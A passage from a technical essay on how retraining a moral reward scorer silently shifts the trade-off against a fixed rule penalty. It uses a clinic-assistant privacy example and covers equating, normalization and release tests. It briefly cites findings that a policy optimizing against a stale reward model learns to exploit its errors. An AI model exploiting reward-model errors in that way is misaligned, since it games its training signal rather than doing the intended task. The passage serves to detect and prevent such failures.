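The second row shows the best argument for equal ranges, which is that adding a draft between the existing extremes changes the variance but not the range. Sampled drafts are often near-copies, and it seems wrong that writing the same reply twice should change the value of a rule. The argument for equal variance is that one outlier draft can set the range, though the third row is a problem for both methods.

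The other rival is to fix the scale with agreed cases: find a choice where both theories agree on what is at stake, and use it as the common unit. MacAskill shows how this can go wrong between theories. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, for example by taking the square root of the years someone has lived. For a 16-year-old, nine more years are worth √25 − √16 = 1 on that theory and 9 on utilitarianism. For a 64-year-old they are worth about 0.54 and 9. One prioritarian point is thus worth 9 utilitarian points by the first case and 16.5 by the second. (The thesis rounds this to 18.)

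Within a single moral view, a conflict like that is useful. Suppose the clinic's staff agree that the assistant should not disclose the result to the worried relative, where the scorer puts disclosure ahead by 0.9, but should disclose it to a paramedic treating the unconscious patient, where the lead is 9.1. The penalty must then be between 0.9 and 9.1. If they also agree that a legal guardian should get the result, but the scorer puts disclosure only 0.6 ahead there, no single penalty fits all three cases. The staff can then find out whether the rule needs an exception for guardians or the scorer has misjudged the case.

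Whoever picks the agreed cases has a great deal of power over the result, but the cases are at least written down where others can dispute them. Ecoffet and Lehman treat eliciting a common scale from people as a serious alternative to their own methods. Equal variance and equal range also determine how large a gain in moral score outweighs a breach of privacy, so developers who use either one have made a moral choice. They should state that choice and give their reasons, as they would for a penalty set by hand.

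## What happens to the trade-off when the scorer is retrained?

A penalty set from agreed cases is tied to the scorer in use when the staff agreed on them. If the clinic's developers retrain that scorer, the size of its points may change, but the penalty in the configuration file stays at 2. Retraining is normal practice. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) recommend periodically collecting new human feedback and training a new reward model on it, because a policy that keeps optimizing against an old one learns to exploit its errors.

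### A stretch, a shift and a remainder

A simple model of a retrained scorer is

S′ = aS + b + e

S is a response's old score and S′ is its new one. Multiplying by a stretches or compresses the whole scale, and adding b moves every score up or down by the same amount. The remainder, e, is the difference between S′ and the straight line aS + b, and it varies from response to response.

When a system compares two responses to the same prompt, b cancels. If e is small enough to ignore, a violation now wins when aΔS > c, which is the same as

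ΔS > c/a

If retraining multiplies the gaps between moral scores by a, a penalty of c is worth c/a points on the old scale. At a = 2.5, a penalty of 2 is worth only 0.8 old points, less than the 0.9 by which disclosing the test result leads helping without disclosing. Disclosing now scores 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 and helping without disclosing scores 2.25, so the assistant discloses. It switches to disclosing once a exceeds 2/0.9, or about 2.22. The order of the four drafts' moral scores stays the same, so the scorer's ranking accuracy doesn't change.

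The last column of this table is for a policy that can only disclose or help, starts at 50% and trains with τ = 1.

| Stretch a | Penalty in old points | Best total | Predicted share preferring disclosure to helping | Disclosure rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | Help | 61% | 18% |
| 1 | 2 | Help | 71% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | Help | 79% | 34% |
| 2 | 1 | Help | 86% | 45% |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | Disclose | 90% | 56% |

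A system that picks the best draft behaves the same until a passes 2.22 and then switches completely, while a trained policy changes gradually. With these four drafts, GRPO reacts even sooner, because disclosure's total was exactly at the group mean under the old scorer, so any stretch above 1 lifts it above the mean. Disclosure's advantage is about 0.65 at a = 1.5, where helping still has the higher total, and 1.0 at a = 2.5.

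The effect can also be large across many prompts. If ΔS is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, stretching the scores by a factor of 2.5 raises the share of prompts where the violation wins from 2.3% to 21%.

### Why a is rarely 1

Retraining can change nearly everything that sets a scorer's scale. Cleaner labels and longer training tend to widen the gaps between scores, and a new base model or output layer can change their spread completely. More data can widen or narrow these gaps, since it may help the scorer tell cases apart but may also add contradictory labels.

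Few of these changes are exactly linear. Suppose 10% of the old labels were random flips and the new data has none. A pair with a true score gap of 1 would have had an old gap of about 0.78, so cleaning the labels multiplies the gap by about 1.3. A pair with a true gap of 3 would have had an old gap of about 1.8, so its gap grows by a factor of about 1.6. The penalty therefore loses more of its relative weight when the rule-breaking option has a large lead in moral score, which is when it was already closest to winning.

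### Clearer judgment or overconfidence?

With a = 2.5, the scorer predicts that 90% of raters will judge disclosing morally better than helping, up from 71%. The new scorer may have picked up a real consensus that noisy labels had hidden, or it may be overconfident. The developers can find out by asking new raters. If 71% of them prefer disclosure, the average loss on that pair rises from 0.60 under the old scorer to 0.75 under the new one. If 90% prefer it, the loss falls from 0.43 to 0.31.

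Even if the new prediction is right, the developers still have to decide whether the assistant should disclose the test results. In Bradley–Terry units, a penalty of c = 2 requires 88% predicted support for breaking the rule. If the developers chose 2 because they wanted that threshold, disclosure now meets it, and the assistant is following their policy with better information. But if they chose 2 because it kept test results private in trial runs, they were relying on the old scorer's prediction of 71%, and the rule no longer protects the results now that the scorer is more accurate.

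Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, describe this problem from experience at Google. When one system takes another model's output as an input, an unannounced improvement to that model can harm the receiving system, which has probably adapted to the old errors. They make the same point about decision thresholds that people set by hand, such as the score above which a filter marks an email as spam. After the model updates on new data, the old threshold may no longer be valid, and updating many thresholds by hand is slow and error-prone.

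A violation penalty is a threshold of this kind, because it sets how far ahead in moral score a violating option must be to win. Sculley and colleagues also criticize systems that store such parameters as bare numbers, with no record of whether a number is, for example, a decision threshold or a multiplier on log-odds. A line that reads "c = 2" has this defect, because a reader can't tell which scorer's points it refers to. The paper offers engineering advice but no measurements.

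### How much do real scorers change?

No one seems to have published an experiment that retrains a moral scorer, keeps the rule penalty fixed and measures how behavior changes. The available measurements come from scorers of toxicity, research proposals, essays and helpfulness.

Perspective API is a widely used online service that rates how likely a comment is to seem toxic, from 0 to 1. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored a public dataset of about 100,000 text passages that other researchers had scored with the service by September 2020. Each passage consists of a prompt and its continuation. By February 2023, the number of prompts scoring above 0.5, the usual cutoff for "toxic", had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was identical. (That is a drop of 46%; the paper gives 49%.) The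 average prompt score fell by 34%.

The original researchers had chosen the passages so that a quarter fell in each quarter of the scale.

| Toxicity score | Passages when published | Passages in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | about 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | about 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

About half the passages had once scored above 0.5. In 2023, about half scored above 0.25, so a developer would have had to halve the cutoff to flag the same share. If the clinic used a score like this to detect violations, an update could weaken the rule without changing c, because V would equal 1 less often.

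HELM, a public benchmark, used Perspective API to compare the toxicity of 37 language models. About six months after HELM's launch, rescoring the same outputs changed the results of 13 models and produced 24 changes in the ranking. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained the largest changes they measured, and Hartmann and colleagues (2026) report that the service updated its model periodically "without versioning or disclosure". Perspective API's last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which offers no direct help with migration. Anyone who tuned a penalty or cutoff to the API's scores will have to switch to a different scorer.

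Language-model judges also change when developers install a new version. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three judges score the same machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt. In the next table, separation is the gap between each version's scores for a set of sound proposals and a set of flawed ones. The last column shows the share of the top 30% of proposals that changed between versions.

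| Update | Separation, old version | Separation, new version | Top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 1.88 | 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 1.00 | 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 59% |

Separation nearly quadrupled in one update and fell by two-thirds in another. Separation also depends on how well a judge recognizes flaws, so those ratios aren't estimates of *a*. Zhang and Yang fitted a straight line from old to new scores, and for Gemma the slope was 2.5, the same as in the clinic example. They don't trust that figure, because the old version's scores for the proposals used in the fit all fell within a two-point range. Applying the fitted line to other proposals made the mismatch between versions much worse.

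Some of the turnover in the top 30% is random, because the same judge doesn't always give a proposal the same score twice. Changing versions added between 12 and 35 percentage points of turnover beyond that. The remainder, e, was therefore large in all three updates, and a developer who modeled them as a pure stretch would have missed much of the change.

Mistral's update is close to the case where a = 0. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it still wrote a specific justification for each. When asked to list defects, it also still found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones, so it could detect differences but no longer express them as a number. As a approaches zero, c/a grows without limit. In a blend with this judge, even a tiny penalty would decide most comparisons, because 86% of pairs were tied.

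### Retraining on the same data

A scorer can change even when its developers repeat the same training procedure. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of several tasks and model sizes. The models in each set differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting parameters and the order or selection of its training data. They used five seeds for the initial training on general text and, for each of those, five for the later training on the task.

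Accuracy on held-out data barely varied, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different initial seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time. This held at every model size for two of the three tasks, summarizing posts and helpful dialogue.

These results concern the remainder, since Eisenstein and colleagues don't report how much the scale varied between seeds. They did have to control b. The models' scores for a prompt could have had different zero points, which would have made the median or minimum across models meaningless, so the researchers added a term to the training loss that kept the scores for each pair near zero.

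The experiment suggests that retraining the clinic's scorer on the same data could change which violations come out ahead, even with a = 1. But the experiment's reward models rated helpfulness and summary quality, and the largest, apart from one used only for evaluation, had 3 billion parameters. A larger moral scorer might be more or less stable.

### When only one topic changes

Retraining can also stretch the scores on only one kind of case. Suppose it stretches them by 2.5 on patient privacy, which comes up in 2% of prompts, perhaps because the new data includes many privacy cases. If ΔS previously had a standard deviation of 1 on every topic, its overall standard deviation rises only to 1.05. With c = 2, violations win on 2.7% of all prompts, up from 2.3%. On privacy prompts, the rate rises from 2.3% to 21%.

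A developer who looked only at averages would probably attribute the difference to noise. Raising c to 5 would restore the old trade-off on privacy but make the penalty 2.5 times too large everywhere else.

Real updates have been uneven in this way. Pozzobon and colleagues found that Perspective API's distribution of scores for threats had moved about four times as far as its distribution for flirtation. In the study by Zhang and Yang, the new Gemma version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old one on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest. These changes nearly canceled out, so the new version was only 0.11 stricter on average, a difference that could have been due to chance.

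*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) shows how pooling can hide such changes. Li simulated a mild drop in an AI product's quality on one topic and compared two monitors at three sampling rates. The monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the drop at all three rates, while the one that pooled all topics never detected it. The experiment changed the product rather than a scorer, but averaging dilutes a local change in the same way whatever caused it.

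### Why standard checks miss a stretch

Developers usually compare an old reward model with a new one by accuracy, the share of pairs that each ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. If a developer multiplies every score by 2.5, accuracy stays the same while the variance of the scores rises by a factor of 6.25. A developer who checked the variance would notice, but they also note that developers commonly normalize scores before comparing reward models, which removes the difference.

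Correlation with human ratings also fails to reflect shifts in the average score. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the average scores of the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced version 4.5, the average score fell by 133 points, yet the correlation rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53.

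Quadratically weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that accounts for how far apart two scores are, changed measurably in four of the five version updates. In the Sonnet update it fell from 0.36 to 0.25. Sunkavalli had predicted that kappa would not detect such changes either. So a standard statistic can reveal drift if it depends on the scores' actual values. These updates mainly show changes in b, which cancels when a system compares responses to one prompt. Such changes matter more for a clinic that blocks every response below a fixed score.

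More specialized measures compare two reward functions directly. The best known is EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). EPIC first removes potential shaping, a way of adding rewards at intermediate steps that doesn't change which policy is best. It then computes

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. *STARC* (2023), which compares such measures, notes that two rewards have an EPIC distance of zero if they differ only by shaping and multiplication by a positive number. The reason, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains, is that these changes leave the best policy the same.

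That reasoning holds when the reward is the whole objective. Here the moral score is only one term in a sum, and multiplying one term can change which response is best. EPIC would give a distance of zero between the clinic's old and new scorers if it were applied to the scorers alone, so the developers should apply it to the blended totals instead. For the four drafts, the old totals are −0.2, 0.9, −0.4 and −1.1, and the new ones are 2.5, 2.25, −1.0 and −2.75. The correlation between the old and new totals is 0.81, which gives a distance of 0.31. If the developers had also raised c to 5, every total would be 2.5 times the old one, and the distance would correctly be zero.

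The test only works on a sample with enough violations. Suppose the old moral scores have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated with V. With a = 2.5 and c = 2, the distance is 0.20 if half the responses break the rule, 0.06 if 1% do, and zero if none do. A log of recent conversations is therefore a poor test set if the assistant has already learned to follow the rule. The developers need drafts that break the rule, even if the current assistant would rarely write them.

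### Has the scorer changed, or the policy?

The trade-off can also change while the scorer stays the same, if the assistant learns to write new kinds of responses. This is policy drift, as opposed to scorer drift, in which the same response gets a different score. Rescoring a saved set of old responses distinguishes the two, because policy drift can't affect existing text.

Li had the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labeled items while it scored new items from the product, to tell whether a falling quality score came from a worse product or a changed judge. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs.

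Policy drift still matters for the penalty, because the scorer is less reliable on the outputs that a drifted policy produces. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled new summaries throughout reinforcement learning and used their reward models to rank them. On average, the models agreed less as training progressed, especially when the policy was only weakly constrained to stay near its starting point. The models had learned from the same comparisons, but those comparisons provided little information about the kinds of summaries the policy was now writing.

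Razin and colleagues also prove that the same reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's likely responses and nearly equal scores to another's. The penalty's influence depends on that spread, so a designer can't choose the penalty's size from the scorer alone.

The scorer and the policy often drift together because developers retrain the scorer on new comparisons of the new policy's responses. Suppose the assistant learns to write a more persuasive disclosure, and retraining stretches the scores by a factor of only 1.5. The table shows how far disclosure leads helping in each combination.

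| | Old scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Old drafts | 0.9 | 1.35 |
| New drafts | 1.6 | 2.4 |

With c = 2, helping wins in three of the four cells, and disclosure wins only when the new scorer rates the new drafts. A developer who tested the new scorer on old drafts, and the new assistant with the old scorer, would conclude that both changes were safe.

### What normalization absorbs

If retraining stretches all of the scorer's outputs by the same factor, standard GRPO and one-head PopArt don't correct for it, but z-scoring each term within a group does. Per-term z-scoring also cancels a stretch that affects only privacy prompts, because every draft in a group answers the same prompt, so their scores are all stretched equally.

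Separate PopArt heads correct for a uniform stretch only gradually, because their running statistics still reflect the old scorer. Immediately after the change, moral scores count 2.5 times as much as they should relative to the penalty. If their mean stays the same and β = 0.0003, they still count about 1.3 times as much as they should after 2,300 updates. Meanwhile, the assistant can learn to make some disclosures that the long-run objective would discourage. If only privacy scores are stretched, the heads never fully correct for it, because their running statistics cover all topics.

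Normalization also hides information developers may want. Per-group z-scores are the same whether the scorer predicts 71% or 90% agreement, so even a real change in consensus doesn't affect training. A dashboard that displays only normalized scores won't show the change either. Z-scoring also can't undo a nonlinear transformation or a change in the order of responses.

Z-scoring is least helpful when a scorer collapses, as the Mistral judge did, because it enlarges the tiny differences that remain. If three compliant drafts tie and the only draft that breaks the rule scores slightly higher, the moral term exactly cancels the penalty at equal weights, so training does not discourage the violation.

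## How can the trade-off be held steady when the scorer changes?

Z-scoring adjusts to a new scorer without anyone having to measure what changed, but it doesn't preserve the exchange rate the designer set between rule penalties and moral scores. Developers who want to keep that rate have to measure the change and correct for it, or limit how much the change can affect the blended objective.

### Anchor cases

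Exam providers have the same problem whenever they write a new version of a test. If the average mark rises, raw marks alone can't show whether the students improved or the test got easier, as NCME's *Module 6 Linking and Equating I CTT Methods* (2025) points out. The standard remedy is equating, which Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, describes as the way testing programs maintain their reporting scales. In one design, the same people take both versions. For a scorer, this means having the old and new versions rate the same fixed responses, or anchor cases:

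1. Choose responses whose relative standing people agree on, and save their scores from the old scorer.
2. Score the same responses with the new scorer.
3. Estimate a and b in S′ = aS + b.
4. Convert every later score back with S = (S′ − b)/a.

Suppose the clinic's anchors are the helpful reply, at 0.9, and the lecture, at −1.1. The new scorer gives them 2.25 and −2.75. The gap grows from 2 points to 5, so a is 2.5 and b is 0. The new scorer gives disclosing the test result 4.5, which converts back to 1.8 on the old scale. With c = 2, the assistant again helps without disclosing. Raising c to 5 without converting the scores would lead to the same choice.

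Some kinds of equating correct only the constant offset, b. The *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to test-equating software, lists one of these, mean equating, among the straight-line methods. Mean equating shifts all scores by the same amount, so it has no effect on a choice between two responses to one prompt. The clinic therefore needs a method that corrects the slope.

Anchors should come in pairs that answer the same prompt, because the free constant in a Bradley–Terry score can differ between prompts. If the lecture had come from another conversation whose scores all rose by 1, it would have moved to −1.75, and a would have come out as 2. With pairs, developers can ignore b and fit the gaps directly:

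a = sum of (ΔS × ΔS′) / sum of (ΔS)²

Two anchors are too few in practice. If retraining also adds a random change with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each score, an estimate from one pair with a gap of 2 is typically off by about 0.35. With 40 such pairs, the error is about 0.06. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested straight-line corrections that convert a judge's scores to human ratings. With fewer than about 40 anchors, the 95% interval for the result included zero, so the paper calls the correction unreliable below that number. It worked better to show the judge the same human-rated items as examples during scoring.

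Sunkavalli reports that 30 to 100 anchor essays were enough to remove most of the error that anchoring can correct. The 133-point drop in the Sonnet update shrank to 0.1 points. Disagreements about particular essays remained, as they would with any correction that only shifts or stretches the scale.

Developers should save the anchor scores before they need them. During Sunkavalli's study, a provider withdrew one of the 12 judges, and none of the 12 test essays sent to it afterwards got a score. The saved scores also let developers convert each new scorer's results directly to the original scale. If they instead convert each version to the one before it, independent errors of 5% per retraining typically accumulate to about 16% after ten retrainings.

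Human ratings can replace the old scorer. *Rating the Raters* (2026) does this for hate speech, a subject close to moral scoring. It builds a scale from human annotations, then holds each comment's position on that scale fixed while it estimates how language-model raters use their categories. A clinic that did this would not carry forward the old scorer's mistakes but would have to pay for many more human ratings.

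### When the anchors themselves have changed

A single value of a works only if all scores stretch by the same factor. If only privacy scores stretch, by a factor of 2.5, and all the anchors are privacy cases, the correction makes the penalty too large in all other cases, just as raising c to 5 would. If half the anchors are privacy cases and a comes out as 1.75, the penalty is too small for privacy cases and too large for the rest.

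*Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of how test questions can work differently for different groups, describes the same failure. A badly chosen anchor can hide a change in some questions and create an apparent change in others. Some procedures start with a provisional set of anchors, drop those that seem to have changed, and repeat until the set stops changing. This works best when most anchors are stable. If retraining has changed most of them, the procedure may drop the few that are still stable.

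The alternative is a separate value of *a* for each topic. At 40 pairs for each of 20 topics, the clinic would need 800 pairs. One value per topic may still be too coarse. *InfAlign* (2024) took 100 responses to each of 10 prompts and compared a helpfulness reward model's scores with the responses' ranks. The relationship between score and rank differed from prompt to prompt.

*Terminal-RSI* (2026) illustrates how a training team might keep the trade-off steady. It trains agents that work through the command line, and it divides the reward for passing checks by a number set separately for each family of tasks. These divisors range from 1 to 795, with a default of 82 for families it has no data on. Fixed rules then adjust them. For example, if at least 20 failed attempts in a family average a reward of 0.60 or more, the divisor doubles. In a later set of attempts, failed ones still received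 about half of all the reward. The paper says that isolating the divisors' effect would take further matched comparisons.

Anchors also become less useful if developers train the new scorer on them, because the scorer may then separate the anchors much more widely than similar responses it has never seen. Suppose the stretch is 2.5 on the anchors but only 1.5 elsewhere. Multiplying a 2-point penalty by 2.5 then makes it worth about 3.3 old points on new cases, so the rule becomes stricter even though the correction looks perfect on the anchors.

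If the new scores are a nonlinear function of the old ones, the conversion between them must also be nonlinear. One method, equipercentile equating, maps the new score at each percentile to the old score at the same percentile. It can correct for a new scale that is stretched more at the top than at the bottom, but it needs many anchors near the top, where a high moral score comes closest to outweighing the penalty for a violation.

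Repeated recalibrations can also disagree. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) rewards programs partly by comparing their running times with stored times for human-written programs, after applying a linear correction to the stored times. Two recalibrations produced different but plausible corrections. The choice of correction for training had little effect on the final results, but the choice for scoring the finished models changed them substantially. A developer who recalibrates both the reward and the test could therefore mistake a change in measurement for a change in the model's behavior.

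### Frozen statistics

Xu and colleagues wanted to avoid the swings in reward statistics that they saw early in training. Before reinforcement learning starts, they sample many responses from the starting policy and measure each reward's mean, μ, and standard deviation, σ. They then hold those numbers fixed and convert every later reward to

clip((reward − μ)/σ, −5, 5)

Values beyond ±5 become ±5, a limit they give as an example.

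Because μ and σ are fixed, the exchange rate no longer changes as the policy learns to follow the rule. But the designer's penalty c still cancels, as it does with z-scores from each group, so the gap between a compliant response and a violation on the rule term depends on the starting policy's violation rate instead. The table shows the size of this gap.

| Violation rate at the start | Gap without clipping | Gap with clipping at ±5 |
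|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 5.0 |

At a starting rate of 1%, a violation lies 9.95 standard deviations below the mean. Clipping moves it to −5, which roughly halves the penalty. The limit takes effect whenever the starting rate is below about 3.8%, which is likely for a rule the policy already mostly follows. If the moral scores had a standard deviation of 1, the exchange rate would be 5.1 points per violation. A designer who wanted 2 points would have to multiply the clipped rule term by about 0.39.

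Rare violations are also hard to measure. If 0.1% of responses contain a violation, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. The penalty's standard deviation in that sample would then be zero, so it couldn't be used as a divisor.

A saved mean and standard deviation become outdated when developers replace the scorer. Suppose the old moral scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and half the starting policy's responses broke the rule. The penalty for a violation is then 2 standard deviations. Disclosure breaks the rule and leads helping by only 0.9 on the moral score, so helping wins. If the new scorer stretches the moral scores by a factor of 2.5 and the trainer still divides by the old standard deviation of 1, disclosure's lead grows to 2.25, which exceeds the penalty, so disclosure wins.

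A shift can do even more damage. If the new scorer adds 10 to every score, the clinic's four drafts get 11.8, 10.9, 9.6 and 8.9, and clipping turns all of them into 5. The added 10 would cancel out if the raw scores were compared, but after clipping the moral score no longer affects how the drafts rank, so a draft that lectures the relative gets as much moral credit as one that helps.

Developers can avoid both problems by keeping the starting policy's responses as well as the statistics. They rescore those responses with the new scorer and freeze the new mean and standard deviation. This requires neither the old scorer nor any human agreement, but it treats all extra spread in the scores as a change of scale. If the new scorer keeps the old scale but adds random error with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the scores rises from 1 to 1.41, and dividing by it shrinks real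 moral differences in the scores by nearly a third.

### Forcing equal contributions

Xu and colleagues also tried to balance the normalized rewards during training. Their first method calculated each reward's share of the total as its average value times its weight, and adjusted the weights until all shares were equal.

The weights and rewards oscillated. According to Xu and colleagues, the model learned formatting quickly, so the method cut the weight on formatting and raised the weight on medical reasoning, which the model couldn't yet do well. Formatting then got worse, its weight rose again, and the cycle repeated. Between steps 200 and 400, the model's use of image search also collapsed. The measure of contribution may have made things worse, because freezing the statistics on the starting policy makes every reward average zero for that policy. The shares at the start of training are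 therefore close to zero divided by zero.

Their second method multiplies each reward's base weight by three factors. The first raises the weight when the reward is below its target, the second raises it when average confidence in the reward falls below 50%, and the third lowers it when the reward largely duplicates others. Senior doctors then judged answers to 100 hard cases without knowing which model had written each answer.

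| Weighting method | Severe errors | Mild errors |
|---|---|---|
| Equal contributions | 21 | 63 |
| Equal contributions plus instruction fine-tuning | 13 | 58 |
| Adaptive weights | 9 | 58 |

The result favors adaptive weights over forced equality, but it doesn't test freezing the scale, because both methods used the same frozen scale. Adaptive weights also don't hold a trade-off steady. If a rule's normalized reward is half a standard deviation below its target and the sensitivity setting is 1, the rule's weight rises by 65%, so a violation is penalized more heavily until the policy improves. That may be sensible during training, but it means nobody can read the trade-off from the configuration file.

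### Bounded transformations

Another approach limits how much any moral score can add. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace a Bradley–Terry score with

u = log(1 / (1 + exp(−(S − S_ref))))

S_ref is the score of a good-enough reference response to the same prompt. The expression inside the logarithm is the predicted share of raters who prefer the response to the reference. The logarithm of a share can't exceed zero, so u levels off for excellent responses. For responses well below the reference, u is almost linear in the score.

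The next table shows the formula's results for the old scorer and for one that multiplies every score by 2.5, with "helping without disclosing" as the reference.

| Response | Old S | Old u | New S | New u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the result | 1.8 | −0.34 | 4.5 | −0.10 |
| Help without disclosing | 0.9 | −0.69 | 2.25 | −0.69 |
| Refuse | −0.4 | −1.54 | −1.0 | −3.29 |
| Lecture the relative | −1.1 | −2.13 | −2.75 | −5.01 |

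Disclosure's lead over helping grows only from 0.35 to 0.59. The lead can't exceed 0.69, the logarithm of 2, however far the scorer stretches. With c = 2, disclosure therefore never beats the reference.

That protection disappears when the compliant options are poor. If the assistant can think only of disclosing or refusing, disclosure scores 1.20 higher than refusal under the old scorer and 3.19 higher under the new one. A penalty of 2 therefore blocks disclosure under the old scorer but not under the new one. The gap widens because these scores fall on the straight part of the curve, where stretching the inputs stretches the outputs by almost the same factor.

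The bound also discards information about how strong a moral reason is. For the paramedic treating the unconscious patient, disclosure had a raw score of 10 and easily beat helping. After the transformation, its lead is just under 0.69, so it loses at c = 2. The designer could lower c to 0.5, which permits disclosure to the paramedic and still forbids it to the worried relative, where the lead is 0.35. But under the new scorer, the lead in the relative's case is 0.59, which is enough to permit disclosure there too. A penalty small enough to distinguish the two cases therefore needs recalibration when the scorer changes. A large penalty is robust to stretching because it makes the rule nearly absolute whenever a decent compliant response exists.

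The choice of reference works like a weight. If the clinic used refusing as its reference, disclosure would score only 0.14 higher than helping under the old scorer, because both would be on the flat part of the curve. Wang and colleagues used stock refusals as the reference for harmlessness and about the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores for helpfulness. When they used zero as the reference for every prompt, the results were worse than with raw scores, which makes sense because zero has no fixed meaning on a Bradley–Terry scale. For the same reason, developers should store the reference response and rescore it with each new scorer.

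Wang and colleagues derived the formula for combining learned rewards. Adding the transformed values gives the log-probability that a response is good in every respect, if those judgments are independent. In their experiments with helpfulness and harmlessness, this method did better than the best weighted sum of raw scores. In single-reward tests, models trained with the transformed reward relied less on shortcuts such as telling people to consult a professional. The experiments did not include a rule penalty or a change of scorer.

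A plain probability is also bounded, and if it is calibrated, its unit doesn't depend on the scorer. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model with a judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, even as the model's answers changed. Two scorers that both stayed calibrated would need no conversion. But the experiment used the same judge throughout, and its questions had an answer key. For moral judgments, the clinic would have to calibrate against the share of people who prefer each response.

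### Refitting the penalty

Developers can also leave the new scores unchanged and choose a new penalty, c. They need pairs of responses, one violating and one compliant, for which people agree on which should win. They then choose the c that ranks the most pairs correctly. They can fit c with a hinge loss, as Mu and colleagues did for their rule weights.

A penalty set for the old scorer can be far too small or far too large for a new one. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) tried penalties from 100 to 1,000 on a control task with a constraint on where each run had to end. At 100, the policy didn't learn to meet the constraint, and at 1,000, training became unstable. The best setting was 350, at which 79.7% of runs met the constraints. If a new scorer stretched the scale by 2.5, a penalty left at 350 would be equivalent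 to 140 on the old scale. The sweeps used one random seed, and the task didn't involve morality.

Refitting fails when no single penalty fits all the pairs, as happened when the staff added the legal guardian to their agreed cases. Retraining the scorer can create such a conflict by changing which cases have the larger leads.

Some methods, like *Safety as a Budget*, refit the penalty continuously to keep violations near a limit. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) updates a multiplier on each constraint during training. It normalizes each term before applying the multipliers, so that changing one reliably changes behavior. But if the clinic starts treating more emergencies and therefore makes more disclosures, the multiplier will rise to keep disclosures under the limit, even when each one is justified.

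### A release test near indifference

The clinic can test whether any of these corrections worked before it starts using the new scorer. Mu and colleagues ran a similar test before reinforcement learning, measuring how often the total reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one on held-out examples. But the rules were meant to outweigh the learned score in all of those comparisons. To test an exchange rate, the clinic needs some cases in which the rule should narrowly outweigh the learned score and others in which it should narrowly fall short.

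Suppose the clinic's staff agree on these four cases. The scores are illustrative, and the last three columns show what the assistant would do under the new scorer.

| Person asking | Disclosure's lead, old scorer | Agreed outcome | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried relative | 0.9 | Keep private | Disclose | Keep private | Keep private |
| Housemate who wants to avoid infection | 1.7 | Keep private | Disclose | Disclose | Keep private |
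| Ward nurse about to give the patient medicine | 2.4 | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose |
| Paramedic with the unconscious patient | 9.1 | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose |

A penalty of c = 3 would pass a test with only the relative and the paramedic, but the housemate's case shows that it is still too small.

A full test might have 100 pairs in which disclosure led by 1.5 to 1.9 under the old scorer and should lose, and 100 in which it led by 2.1 to 2.5 and should win. If the leads are evenly spread and retraining stretches the scores by only 1.25, 75 of the first 100 pairs change winner. In 200 randomly chosen prompts, with leads normally distributed around 0 and a standard deviation of 1, only about six would. The pattern of failures also points to the cause:

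- If the rule loses pairs it should win and the other side is unaffected, the scores have stretched relative to c.
- If the rule wins pairs it should lose and the other side is unaffected, the scores have shrunk.
- If both sides fail at similar rates, the scorer has reordered cases, and no single penalty will repair that.
- If the failures cluster in one topic, that topic needs its own anchors.

A pass mark of zero failures would be unrealistic, because random changes to the gaps with a standard deviation of 0.5 would flip about 28% of the pairs on each side even with no stretch. Developers can find the normal failure rate by retraining the old scorer on the same data with a different random seed and running the test on the retrained scorer.

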